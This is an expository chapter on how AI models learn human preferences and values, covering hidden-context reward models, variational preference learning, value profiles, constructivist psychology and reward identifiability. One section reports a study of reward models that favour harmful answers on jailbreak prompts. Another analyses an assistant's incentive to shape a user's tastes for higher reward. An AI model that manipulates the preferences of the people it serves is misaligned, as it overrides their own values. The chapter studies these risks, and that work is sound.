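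P(a beats b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The other version, called categorical, divides the probability among a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. In both, training adjusts the distributions to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible.

Suppose that, for the ten colleagues, cake has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1. Fruit has a mean of 0 and soup a mean of −0.05, both with a standard deviation of 0.01. The formula then predicts that cake beats fruit 60% of the time and soup 62% of the time, and that fruit nearly always beats soup. The true figures are 60%, 60% and 100%. The wide curve for cake shows that an unobserved factor strongly affects how people judge cake.

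Siththaranjan and colleagues use r² to measure this for a whole dataset. It is the variance of the means divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance of the distributions. An r² of 1 would mean that the visible features of the options explain all of the variation in scores. For the three lunches, r² is about 0.05, so almost all of the variation depends on whom we ask.

To choose more cautiously, we can rank options by a low quantile of their scores, such as the score that an option falls below only 1% of the time, instead of by their mean. Cake has the highest mean, but its 1% quantile is about −2.1, compared with −0.02 for fruit, so a cautious assistant would order fruit.

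### The jailbreak experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. In half of the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half they chose the more harmless one. The reward model's training data did not indicate which criterion the raters had used. The researchers then counted how often the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. They also measured how often its scores matched raters' choices of the more helpful answer to ordinary requests.

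| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curves, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curves, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

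The improvement came from ranking answers by the low quantile, which penalises those that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. Learning a distribution did not help by itself. When answers were ranked by their means, both versions put the harmful answer first more often than the ordinary model did. This tested reward models, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on their scores.

The method also detected the mixture. With normal curves, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A drop in r² is therefore evidence of a mixture, but the level of r² is hard to interpret because the two versions give very different values for the same data.

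We cannot tell from a wide distribution why people's judgements vary. If some colleagues rank cake last because they misread the menu, the curve for cake widens just as it would if they disliked cake, and scoring cake by a low quantile treats their mistake as an objection. The model also draws the score of each option independently, as if a different colleague had judged each dish. It can represent that opinions about cake are divided, but not that the people who rank cake last are the ones who rank fruit first, so it cannot recover anybody's value system.

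### Spread between people and uncertainty about one

One objection is that disagreement among colleagues is different from uncertainty about any one of them. Siththaranjan et al. state that their distributions represent hidden context, not a lack of data, so the spread may remain even with unlimited comparisons. An assistant that treated this spread as doubt about one woman's preferences would still be cautious about cake after watching her choose it every day for a year.

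One model can represent both the variation in values across a population and the uncertainty about each person's values if it has a distribution for the population and a separate posterior for each person. Suppose that in a large office 70% of people value fruit one unit above cake, 30% value cake one unit above fruit, and everyone chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The model gives a newcomer a 70% prior probability of valuing fruit more, then updates it by Bayes' rule after each order she places.

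| Her orders so far | Probability that she values fruit more | Share of the office that does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| One cake | 46% | 70% |
| Two cakes | 24% | 70% |
| Five cakes | 1.5% | 70% |

The two numbers are the same before her first order, so they are easy to confuse. After five orders, the assistant has learned a good deal about her but has no reason to change its estimate for the office. That estimate still matters for the next newcomer and for decisions that cover everybody.

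Variational preference learning does the same thing with neural networks. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes each user by a latent variable z, a short list of unobserved numbers. An encoder network reads a few of the user's comparisons and returns a normal distribution over z. A second network takes an option and a value of z and returns a score, r(a, z). The Boltzmann rule turns the scores into predicted choices. Training penalizes poor predictions and encoder distributions that are far from a prior shared by all users. The prior and the scores together describe how people differ, and the encoder's distribution describes the uncertainty about one person. The encoder only approximates Bayes' rule, so its distribution may be too narrow or too wide.

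The only extra information the method needs, compared with ordinary training, is which comparisons came from the same person. Someone choosing questions for a new user can also use the encoder to find those whose answers would reveal most about z. Asking whether she prefers fruit to a stale sandwich would reveal almost nothing, because everyone gives the same answer. When Poddar and colleagues chose questions this way in a simulated test, they reached the same performance with half as many.

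Comparisons only reveal differences between scores, and the network learned scores of very different sizes for different users. To train policies, they therefore replaced each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that option to a sample of others. This average, a Borda count within one person, puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 but discards some information about how strongly each person feels.

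Poddar and colleagues compared three kinds of reward model for language models. In their "Pets" data, two simulated users agree about the best and worst of four animals but not about the middle two. The other datasets simulate two or four types of user who judge chatbot answers by different standards, such as helpfulness or honesty. The reward models were based on GPT-2, a small language model, and the figures are the shares of comparisons they predicted correctly.

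| | Ordinary | Distributional (DPL) | Variational (VPL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all comparisons | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, only where users disagree | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Chatbot answers, two types of user | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Chatbot answers, four types of user | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The scores near 50% make the other methods look worse than they are, because Poddar and colleagues removed the comparisons on which all users agreed. A model that doesn't know who is asking can hardly beat chance on the rest. The results do show that a few answers are enough to distinguish two types of simulated user. With four types, the advantage over the other methods shrinks to eight percentage points. Real people don't fall into two or four types, and none of the simulated users were confused about what they wanted.

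### Value systems in words

People can't easily check a list of numbers that describes them. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses a short text instead. One language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a profile of the values that might explain them. A second model uses the profile to predict how the person will rate new items. The woman's profile might be "cares about her health when planning ahead, but enjoys a treat when one is in front of her", and she could correct it if it was wrong.

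Sorensen and colleagues tested this on six datasets and relied mainly on the four largest, which cover political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot answers and moral judgements. They measured how much each kind of information about a rater improved the predictions, compared with having no information. Past ratings helped most. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of three language models, preserved more than 70% of the improvement from past ratings in all four datasets. Demographic information such as age, sex and income generally helped little, except in the opinion survey, where political affiliation was highly predictive.

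Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into clusters that each shared one profile. Two clusters kept 60% of the usable information in the toxicity data and 51% in the opinion survey, and eight did about as well as a profile for every rater. Clusters worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements. People may differ in more ways on those questions, or the method may have missed the right groups. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to tell which.

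These results are stronger evidence that people's differences have some structure than the accuracy of variational preference learning is, because they come from real ratings and not only simulated ones. But a profile can predict someone's ratings well and still be wrong about her values. If she tends to rate long answers highly because they look careful, a profile that lists detail as one of her values will predict her ratings well. The method also assumes that each rater has one right answer to each question, so it treats a rater's contradictions only as noise.

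### What a value means and how much it weighs

Two people can disagree because they weigh the same values differently or because they mean different things by them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn the meanings and the weights in separate steps. They start from a list of named values and assume that everyone roughly agrees on what each one means.

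1. For each value, people compare pairs of behaviours and indicate how much better one serves that value than the other. A neural network learns a reward function for the value from these comparisons. This is the value's *grounding*.
2. For each agent, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights on those reward functions that best explain what the agent does.

In their example, a driver cares twice as much about saving time as about saving fuel. The route through the city scores −1.8 for time and −2.0 for fuel, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 for the city and 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 for the motorway. She takes the motorway, although it is slower, because it saves enough fuel to outweigh the lost time. The weights also depend on the units. If we measured time in minutes instead of hours, the same preferences would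 need very different weights.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents with known weights. In the first test, firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives at any cost. The groundings learned from 10,000 comparisons agreed with the true ones on at least 98.7% of new comparisons, and the weights learned from behaviour were within 0.002 of the true weights. The test favoured the method, because the algorithm was given each agent's complete policy instead of a sample of its actions.

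In the second test, simulated drivers crossed part of the Shanghai road network and weighed fuel, comfort and time. The learned policies chose the same routes as the drivers, apart from ties, but the weights were sometimes wrong. For a driver with weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, the algorithm found 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time in this network usually save fuel too, so the algorithm could shift weight between time and fuel without changing the route. Two of the drivers had routes with the same average scores for fuel, comfort and time to two decimal places, even though one ignored fuel and the other gave all three values equal weight. An assistant could plan either driver's trips on today's roads with either set of weights, but with the wrong set it might plan badly if a new road were fast but burned a lot of fuel.

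Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) present a related algorithm in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. It learns one shared grounding and sorts the agents into clusters, each with its own weights and policy. The algorithm alternates between assigning every agent to the cluster that best fits its comparisons and improving the grounding and weights. It also asks agents to compare behaviours produced by its current policies. They tested it on 15 simulated firefighters with five value systems and on 28 simulated cars with 14 value systems.

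| | Comparisons matched, firefighters | Comparisons matched, cars | Largest loss from the policies, firefighters | Largest loss from the policies, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier clustering method, with no new questions | 91.5% | 77.1% | 46.7 | 18.6 |
| Existing method for several objectives (PbMORL) | 92.2% | 89.0% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The loss columns compare the policies learned for the clusters with the best available ones. The earlier method matched 91.5% of the firefighters' comparisons, almost as many as the existing method for several objectives, but the policies based on its rewards were useless because the rewards failed on behaviour that the fixed set of comparisons did not cover. The accuracy figures for reward models above also come from comparisons alone, so they may not show whether those models would lead to good policies.

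The number of clusters does not show how many value systems exist. For the 14 kinds of car, the new method found between four and six clusters, depending on the run. It sometimes learned two clusters that ranked behaviours differently but led to the same policy. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues deliberately trade accuracy against having fewer, more distinct clusters, so the number found depends partly on how they set that balance.

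### One woman with two value systems

We can apply the same idea to the woman's lunches by treating her evening orders and her counter orders as if they came from two people. With β = 1, fruit is again worth 1.39 units more than cake in the evening and 0.85 units less at the counter. Suppose she cares about health and enjoyment, and that fruit is three units better for health while cake is three units more enjoyable. Health then has a weight of 73% in the evening and 36% at the counter. If the gaps were six units instead of three, the weights would be 62% and 43%. Both versions fit her orders equally well, so we need separate evidence about what health and enjoyment mean to her before we can interpret the weights.

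This description keeps the pattern that disappeared when the assistant pooled all twenty orders and concluded that she was indifferent. But it does not establish that both value systems are hers. Someone who thinks she gives in to temptation at the counter can accept every number here and still call the second value system a bias. Poddar and colleagues avoid this dispute by focusing on differences between people who may all be rational, but it is harder to avoid when all the choices are one person's.

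If both value systems are hers, the assistant has to decide how much weight to give each in the standing order. The arithmetic is the same as when we were unsure which of two biases she had, but those weights were probabilities, and evidence from outside the orders could have changed them. Here the assistant may know everything about both value systems and still have to choose the weights, or use a bargaining procedure instead.

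## The view that values are partly formed in the act of choosing

Most of the methods described so far assume that the woman already valued fruit and cake to some degree before anyone offered her lunch. Constructivists, who include many psychologists of decision-making, think that people often work out a preference only when a situation calls for one. On this view, she forms one preference when she orders in the evening and another at the counter, and she may have had no earlier preference for either order to reveal.

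### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), in which students chose between pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. After about an hour of other work, the students considered each bet separately and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play it.

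If people's choices and prices come from the same values, they should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But in the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students put the higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. Students reported preferring their chosen bet just as strongly whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice.

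These answers were hypothetical, so in another experiment 14 students played for real winnings. They made each decision three times, after long instructions on why it was in their interest to name an honest price. Six still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, by Lichtenstein and Slovic, later reported reversals among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

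Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random error around a single preference could explain the results. Suppose a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and makes mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Then

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

Here a is the share of answers in which people chose the safe bet and priced it higher, and d is the same for the risky bet. The reversals are b, where people chose the safe bet but priced the risky one higher, and c, where they did the opposite. The value of p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, but the first experiment gives about 0.29, and the other two also exceed the limit. Chance could explain a small excess, so the researchers also tested the closest possible case, p = ½, in which b and c should be equal, but in the first experiment b was 42.5% and c was 3.1%.

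Their explanation is that the two questions lead people to think differently. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount they could win and adjusts down, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the difference between the possible losses strongly predicted which bet people chose but did not affect their prices. The ratio between the possible winnings predicted which bet they priced higher but not which they chose. An observer who saw only the choices would conclude that these people care a lot about losses and hardly at all about the size of a win, while one who saw only the prices would conclude the reverse.

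The experimenters then tried to talk eleven of the students who had played for real money out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after learning how someone could exploit them. If you price the risky bet at 6 points and the safe one at 4 but would rather play the safe one, I can sell you the risky bet for 6, swap it for the safe one and buy that back for 4. You have then lost 2 points and own no bet, and I can repeat the trades. The other two understood this and still insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

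These results are strong evidence against a single preference with random error, but they do not rule out a single preference with a systematic bias in pricing. To defend that explanation, we would have to say why the choices are right and the prices wrong, and a student who stands by both gives us no reason to trust the choices over the prices.

### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might commit them to a real purchase.

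Although the digits have nothing to do with taste, the students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered between two and three and a half times as much as those whose digits were in the lowest fifth.

| Product | Average offer, lowest digits | Average offer, highest digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
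| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Each fifth contained only about eleven students, so the exact ratios are not reliable. The correlations between digits and offers ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, so the digits accounted for 10% to 27% of the variation in offers. Most of the variation had other causes, which may include stable differences in taste.

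Each student's answers were largely consistent with one another. Over 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices and settle on a figure only when they have to. Suppose a student would accept any price from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If she happens to settle on $25 for the average bottle, she must then value the rare one at more than $25 to be consistent. Her first answer is partly arbitrary, but it constrains her later ones.

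This matters for any method that treats consistency as evidence of an underlying preference. Someone who remembers her earlier choices and tries not to contradict them can pass every test of revealed preference, even if her first choice was an accident. Rankings based on choices that stay stable across contexts have the same problem.

In a second experiment, Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant sound to 132 people, then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50. Over nine further trials, the 50-cent group demanded about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 for the 10-cent group and 44 for people given no figure. Everyone had already heard the sound, so not knowing what they were pricing doesn't explain the difference well. Even the people given no figure had to base their price on something, which weakens the defence of fixed values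 that treats 44 cents as the true price and the other two as distortions.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) discusses Slovic's conclusion that people often construct preferences when asked for them, instead of looking them up in a stable ranking. Some preferences don't need to be constructed, such as preferring a fresh sandwich to a stale one.

### What a preference leaves out

Philosophers reach a similar position by asking what a preference is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept because it ranks one option above another without giving a reason. "Healthy", "beautiful" and "helpful" are thick concepts, which describe a thing as well as judging it. If the assistant knows only that the woman prefers fruit to cake, it cannot tell what she would think of soup, but it can make a good guess once it knows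 that she wants something light before an afternoon of meetings.

They also argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for weighing them. Their example is a person choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equally good.

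A utility function cannot represent two options when neither is better and they are not equal, because it gives each one a number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such cases in real preferences, and conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation. They suggest keeping a separate score for each value, or a range of scores, so that a system can recognise when a choice is hard.

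They model a decision as three steps instead of a single function. A person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs the values against one another as far as she can, and then acts. When we treated her evening and counter orders as coming from two value systems, each system had its own fixed weights for health and enjoyment. In the three-step model, her scores for each lunch may be stable while she decides the weights anew each time, so there are no fixed weights for the assistant to discover.

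Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore restrict reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. For a general assistant, they propose standards that suit its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. This avoids the need to find her utility function, but someone still has to decide how a good assistant should handle the choice of lunch.

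Their criticism applies to a lot of published work. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% did not define values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 53% treated them as static. All 94 papers cited at least one of four well-known works, most of them about training on human feedback, so the sample probably overstates how often the field uses preferences this way. The figure for static values is also uncertain, because pairs of readers agreed on that question only 51% of the time.

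### Values as reasons people can defend

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value". Unlike a ranking of options, these models record why a person cares about something and how her values support one another. For example, she might value health so that she can be there for her children, or honesty because it makes trust possible.

Writing her values down as free text, as in the value profiles described earlier, is only a partial solution. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a chatbot instructed to be helpful. When a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, it could supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas behind the questions, and each is helpful in some sense. They want the model of her values to include rules about what can count as a value and how values relate. One rule might exclude anything a person wants only as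 a means to something else. Another might let a new value replace an old one if it corrects an error or resolves a conflict. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as forms of respect, and would then also know when each should come first.

In one method, a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. The aim is to get past slogans to considerations such as kindness or support. A similar interview about lunch might establish that by "healthy" the woman means having energy in the afternoon, not living to a hundred.

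Such reasons should carry over to new situations better than a ranking does, and other people can question them. But they may be rationalisations, since a woman who takes cake because it is in front of her can still give a good reason for taking it. The rules that separate values from cravings and fads are also normative assumptions that other people may reject. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

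### When asking changes the answer

So far, the assistant has used Bayes' rule to treat her choices as evidence about a value system that existed before she made them. If the first choice creates the preference, this inference can be badly wrong. Suppose she has no view on the first day and picks fruit at random, then orders it for nine more days to be consistent. With the two candidates used at the start, health-first and taste-first, and β = 1, ten fruit orders make the odds on health-first about 22,000 to 1. If she had happened to pick the other option first and kept ordering it, the assistant would have been just as sure of taste-first. The last nine orders are good evidence of what she will order tomorrow, but no evidence of what she wanted before the first.

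Precedent alone doesn't explain her real orders, since she keeps switching in both settings. They are more like the choices in the gambling experiments, where each way of asking brought different considerations to mind.

The assistant cannot avoid the problem by asking her directly, because she can also form a preference while answering a question. She may sincerely say yes to both "Would you like something healthy tomorrow?" and "Would you like a treat tomorrow?" Edelman and colleagues point out that it becomes hard, in a long conversation with a chatbot, to separate what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted.

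### When the assistant changes the person

An assistant that orders lunch every day can also affect what she comes to like. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, actions change the state of the world but the reward function stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define a version in which the reward function can change too:

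M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world, and A is the set of actions. Θ contains the reward functions the person might have, each labelled by a value of θ. T gives the probabilities of what happens next, including how θ changes. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a, as judged by the person when her reward function is θ. The same event can therefore have different rewards under different values of θ.

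A two-day example shows the difficulty. Suppose an assistant orders lunch for a woman who starts out valuing a fruit lunch at 1 and a cake lunch at 0. Eating fruit doesn't change her values, but eating cake on the first day gives her a taste for it, so from the second day she values cake at 3 and fruit at 0. The assistant can order fruit on both days or cake on both days.

| Whose values count | Fruit twice | Cake twice |
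|---|---|---|
| Her original self, for both days | 2 | 0 |
| Her cake-loving self, for both days | 0 | 6 |
| Whoever she is on each day, for that day | 2 | 3 |

Her original self ranks fruit first, and her later self ranks cake first. If the assistant adds up each day's reward as she values it that day, it has an incentive to give her the taste for cake, even though her original self would object. This incentive depends on her later self's 3 being on the same scale as her original self's 1. We could not learn from her choices whether it is, because she never chooses as both selves at once.

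Kanwal and Tran explain that, in this framework, common methods favour different selves. Inverse reinforcement learning gives priority to the early preferences in a person's demonstrations, while training on human feedback gives priority to the judgements the person makes later, after interacting with the system. Recommender systems favour whatever engages people at the moment.

Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule that accepts a policy only if all her possible reward functions rank it at least as high as doing nothing. If she would eat fruit on both days without the assistant, the rule rejects both cake and fruit followed by cake, because her original self ranks them lower. Kanwal and Tran object that such a rule would often recommend doing nothing, since almost any change is worse for some possible self.

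### Judging the path

Kanwal and Tran assume that systems which interact with people will influence their preferences, whether or not anyone intends it. They cite a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users in which changing what appeared in people's feeds shifted the emotion they expressed. A shift in expressed emotion is not a change in values, but it shows that a system can affect people without any attempt to persuade them.

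They therefore propose judging the whole path along which a person's preferences and beliefs develop. A system should try to increase her well-being over that path, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** Conflict between her immediate wants, goals, commitments and deeper values, added up over time, stays below a limit.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person she is at the end does not regret the path beyond a set tolerance.
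- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system does not make her factual beliefs less accurate, on average.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

In the lunch example, reflective endorsement alone does not help choose between the policies, because the person ends up approving of whichever one was followed. She still prefers fruit after two fruit lunches, but she prefers cake after two cake lunches.

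Bounded influence could separate the two, depending on how the bound is defined. Kanwal and Tran measure the gap between her expected preferences and the baseline at each step, and limit both the gap at any one step and the sum of all the gaps. Suppose the assistant permanently lowers the weight she gives health by one percentage point. The daily gap is 0.01, so the sum over a year is 3.65. A limit of 0.5 on the sum would rule out this tiny change but allow a gap of 0.2 that lasted two days, unless the limit on single steps ruled that out.

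Kanwal and Tran leave several choices open, including how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict and distance, where to set the limits, which baseline to use and how to estimate errors in belief. They also concede that other constraints are possible, and that comparison with no intervention is the wrong test for someone already on a harmful path, such as addiction. The system cannot observe a person's well-being directly, so it has to estimate it from the same behaviour and feedback that it influences. The framework is useful mainly as a list of decisions that anyone building such a system will make, knowingly or not.

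### What construction may draw on

Someone who believes values are stable can accept nearly all of the experimental evidence, because people may construct their choices from values they already hold. The students in Ariely and colleagues' experiment had no fixed price for wine, but nearly all of them ranked the better bottle higher. The gamblers' choices conflicted with the prices they gave, but both reflected a wish to win money and avoid losing it.

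Kanwal and Tran include broader values in their account. They cite research finding that people in many cultures organise what they care about around a few shared dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and they describe these dimensions as relatively persistent. If that is right, the constructivist evidence concerns surface preferences and the weights people settle on for a particular occasion, and leaves open how stable their broader values are.

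The reply is plausible, but it may not help much in choosing the woman's lunch. She could care about health and enjoyment all her life without either value determining how much cake is too much. An assistant that knew she cared about both could still rule out a lunch that was neither healthy nor enjoyable. To place a standing order for fruit or cake, it would have to make a trade-off that she may not have made herself.

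## How far more data and experiments can narrow the distribution

If an assistant is unsure what the woman values, watching her choose more lunches of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but it cannot separate value systems that predict the same lunches. To separate those, the assistant may have to see her in a different environment, link several choices to the same person, correct its model of how she chooses, or change something and see how she responds. Sometimes it needs none of these, because the same lunch is best under all the remaining value systems.

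### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare what the data can reveal with what the decision requires. Let f(R) be the data that a person with reward function R would produce given unlimited time, and let g(R) be what we want to work out from R, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

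f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Suppose we know only that she ranks fruit first, cake second and soup last. We can then pick the best lunch for her from any menu, but we can't tell whether she would swap a cake for a surprise lunch that is equally likely to be fruit or soup, because she may value cake almost as much as fruit or hardly more than soup.

If two reward functions fit the data equally well, no algorithm can use that data to tell which is correct without further assumptions.

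### People whose rationality we know

Even if we know exactly how a person turns rewards into choices, we cannot fully determine her rewards from her choices, however many we observe. How much uncertainty remains depends on how she chooses and where we observe her.

| Behaviour we observe | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational, in one environment | Every reward function that makes this behaviour optimal |
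| Perfectly rational, in any environments we choose | The scale of the rewards and a constant added to all of them |
| Boltzmann choice with known β, in one environment | One number for each state |
| Boltzmann choice with known β, in two sufficiently different environments | One constant added to all the rewards |

The first two rows come from *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016). A perfectly rational agent behaves the same way if we add a constant to every reward or multiply them all by a positive number. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states give an agent the same incentives as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Equal rewards for every state still fit any behaviour, so they do not require an algorithm to recognise an agent who has such rewards.

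They prove that an observer can remove all the other ambiguity with a small, logarithmic number of experiments if it can choose how actions lead from one state to another. A simple search illustrates how. Since scale and constant are free, we can set fruit to 1 and soup to 0. We offer her either cake or a surprise lunch that is fruit with probability p and soup otherwise. If she takes the cake, she values it at p or more. If we start at p = ½ and halve the remaining range each time, seven offers are enough to find the value of cake to within 0.01. This works only if she never makes a mistake and judges gambles by their average reward.

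Usually we can try only a few environments. Amin and Singh prove that in that case a greedy strategy, whose next experiment is always the one expected to give the most information, is close to the best possible.

### Rewards that cancel along a path

When choices have later consequences, an observer may also be unable to tell when the rewards arrive. Skalse and colleagues describe this with a transformation called potential shaping. We assign a number Φ(s) to every state s, with zero for final states, and replace the reward function R₁ with

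R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action, s′ is the next state and γ is how much a unit of reward counts if it comes one step later. We add a state's number when she enters it and subtract it when she leaves. Over a whole path, everything cancels except the number for the starting state, which is the same whatever she does.

In an earlier example, cake gave her 3 units of pleasure today and took away 2 units tomorrow by making her sluggish. With γ = 0.9, cake was worth 1.2 and fruit was worth 1.5. If we set Φ to −2 for the sluggish state and 0 elsewhere, the new rewards are 1.2 for eating cake and 0 for the next day. Under these rewards she enjoys cake less and does not mind being sluggish, but she makes the same choices.

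The difference matters if she takes up walking after lunch and the walk prevents the sluggishness. Cake is now worth 3 to her, but an assistant that has recorded a reward of 1.2 for eating it will keep ordering fruit. Potential shaping preserves the best policy in every environment with the same γ if we apply the formula to every transition, including the one from cake to a normal next day. But the assistant has never seen cake followed by a normal day, so its data provide no information about the reward for that transition.

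Chance outcomes hide rewards in a similar way. If the dish of the day is soup half the time and curry half the time, her choices can reveal its average reward but not her separate rewards for soup and curry. An average of 1 could come from rewards of 1 and 1 or from 4 and −2. We can ignore the difference unless the odds change, for example because the kitchen starts serving curry more often.

Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged robot for which this kind of ambiguity mattered. When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, a policy from one imitation method failed completely, because the reward that method had learned depended on how the undamaged robot moved. Another method learned the reward separately from a shaping term, and with that reward the robot developed a new crawling gait. The second method is guaranteed to recover the reward, up to a constant, only if the environment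 is deterministic and the reward depends on the state alone.

### A second environment

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate how much stays open under a forward-looking version of the Boltzmann rule. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to one, so they provide only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. Every reward function that fits the policy π has the form

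R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)v(s′)

where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, the sum runs over all next states, and v(s) is the long-run value of state s. We can choose any numbers for v and still reproduce her behaviour exactly.

Cao and colleagues prove that we can usually determine the rewards up to a constant if we also observe her, or someone with the same rewards, with a different discount rate or in a sufficiently different environment. Let x be how much more she enjoys cake than fruit today, and y the effect of being sluggish tomorrow. With β = 1, we can infer from her choices when cake always makes her sluggish that x + 0.9y = −0.3. Suppose that on some days she has a walk planned whatever she eats, and that it prevents the sluggishness half the time. We can infer from her choices on those days that x + 0.45y = 0.6. Subtracting one equation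 from the other gives y = −2, so x = 1.5.

With real data, the two environments need to differ a lot. After 100 lunches of each kind, the standard error of y would be about 0.6 units. If the walk prevented the sluggishness only one time in fifty, the equations would still have a single solution in theory, but the standard error would be about 16 units, eight times the effect we want to measure. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking how sensitive the equations are to small errors, as well as whether they have a unique solution.

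*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions, based on the rank of a matrix, under which two or three experts are enough to identify the reward. According to Rawat and Rust, a learned reward can carry over to a new environment even if we have not fully identified it, provided the environments we observed differ in the right way. Economists have found that some predictions about a policy change are the same under every reward function that fits the data. We can check whether this holds for the decision at hand before running another experiment.

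A known end date can replace the second environment. As the date approaches, later consequences matter less, so her behaviour changes even though her rewards stay the same. Cao and colleagues prove that we can infer her rewards from these changes, up to a constant, if her actions have varied enough effects and we know how she values the state she ends in.

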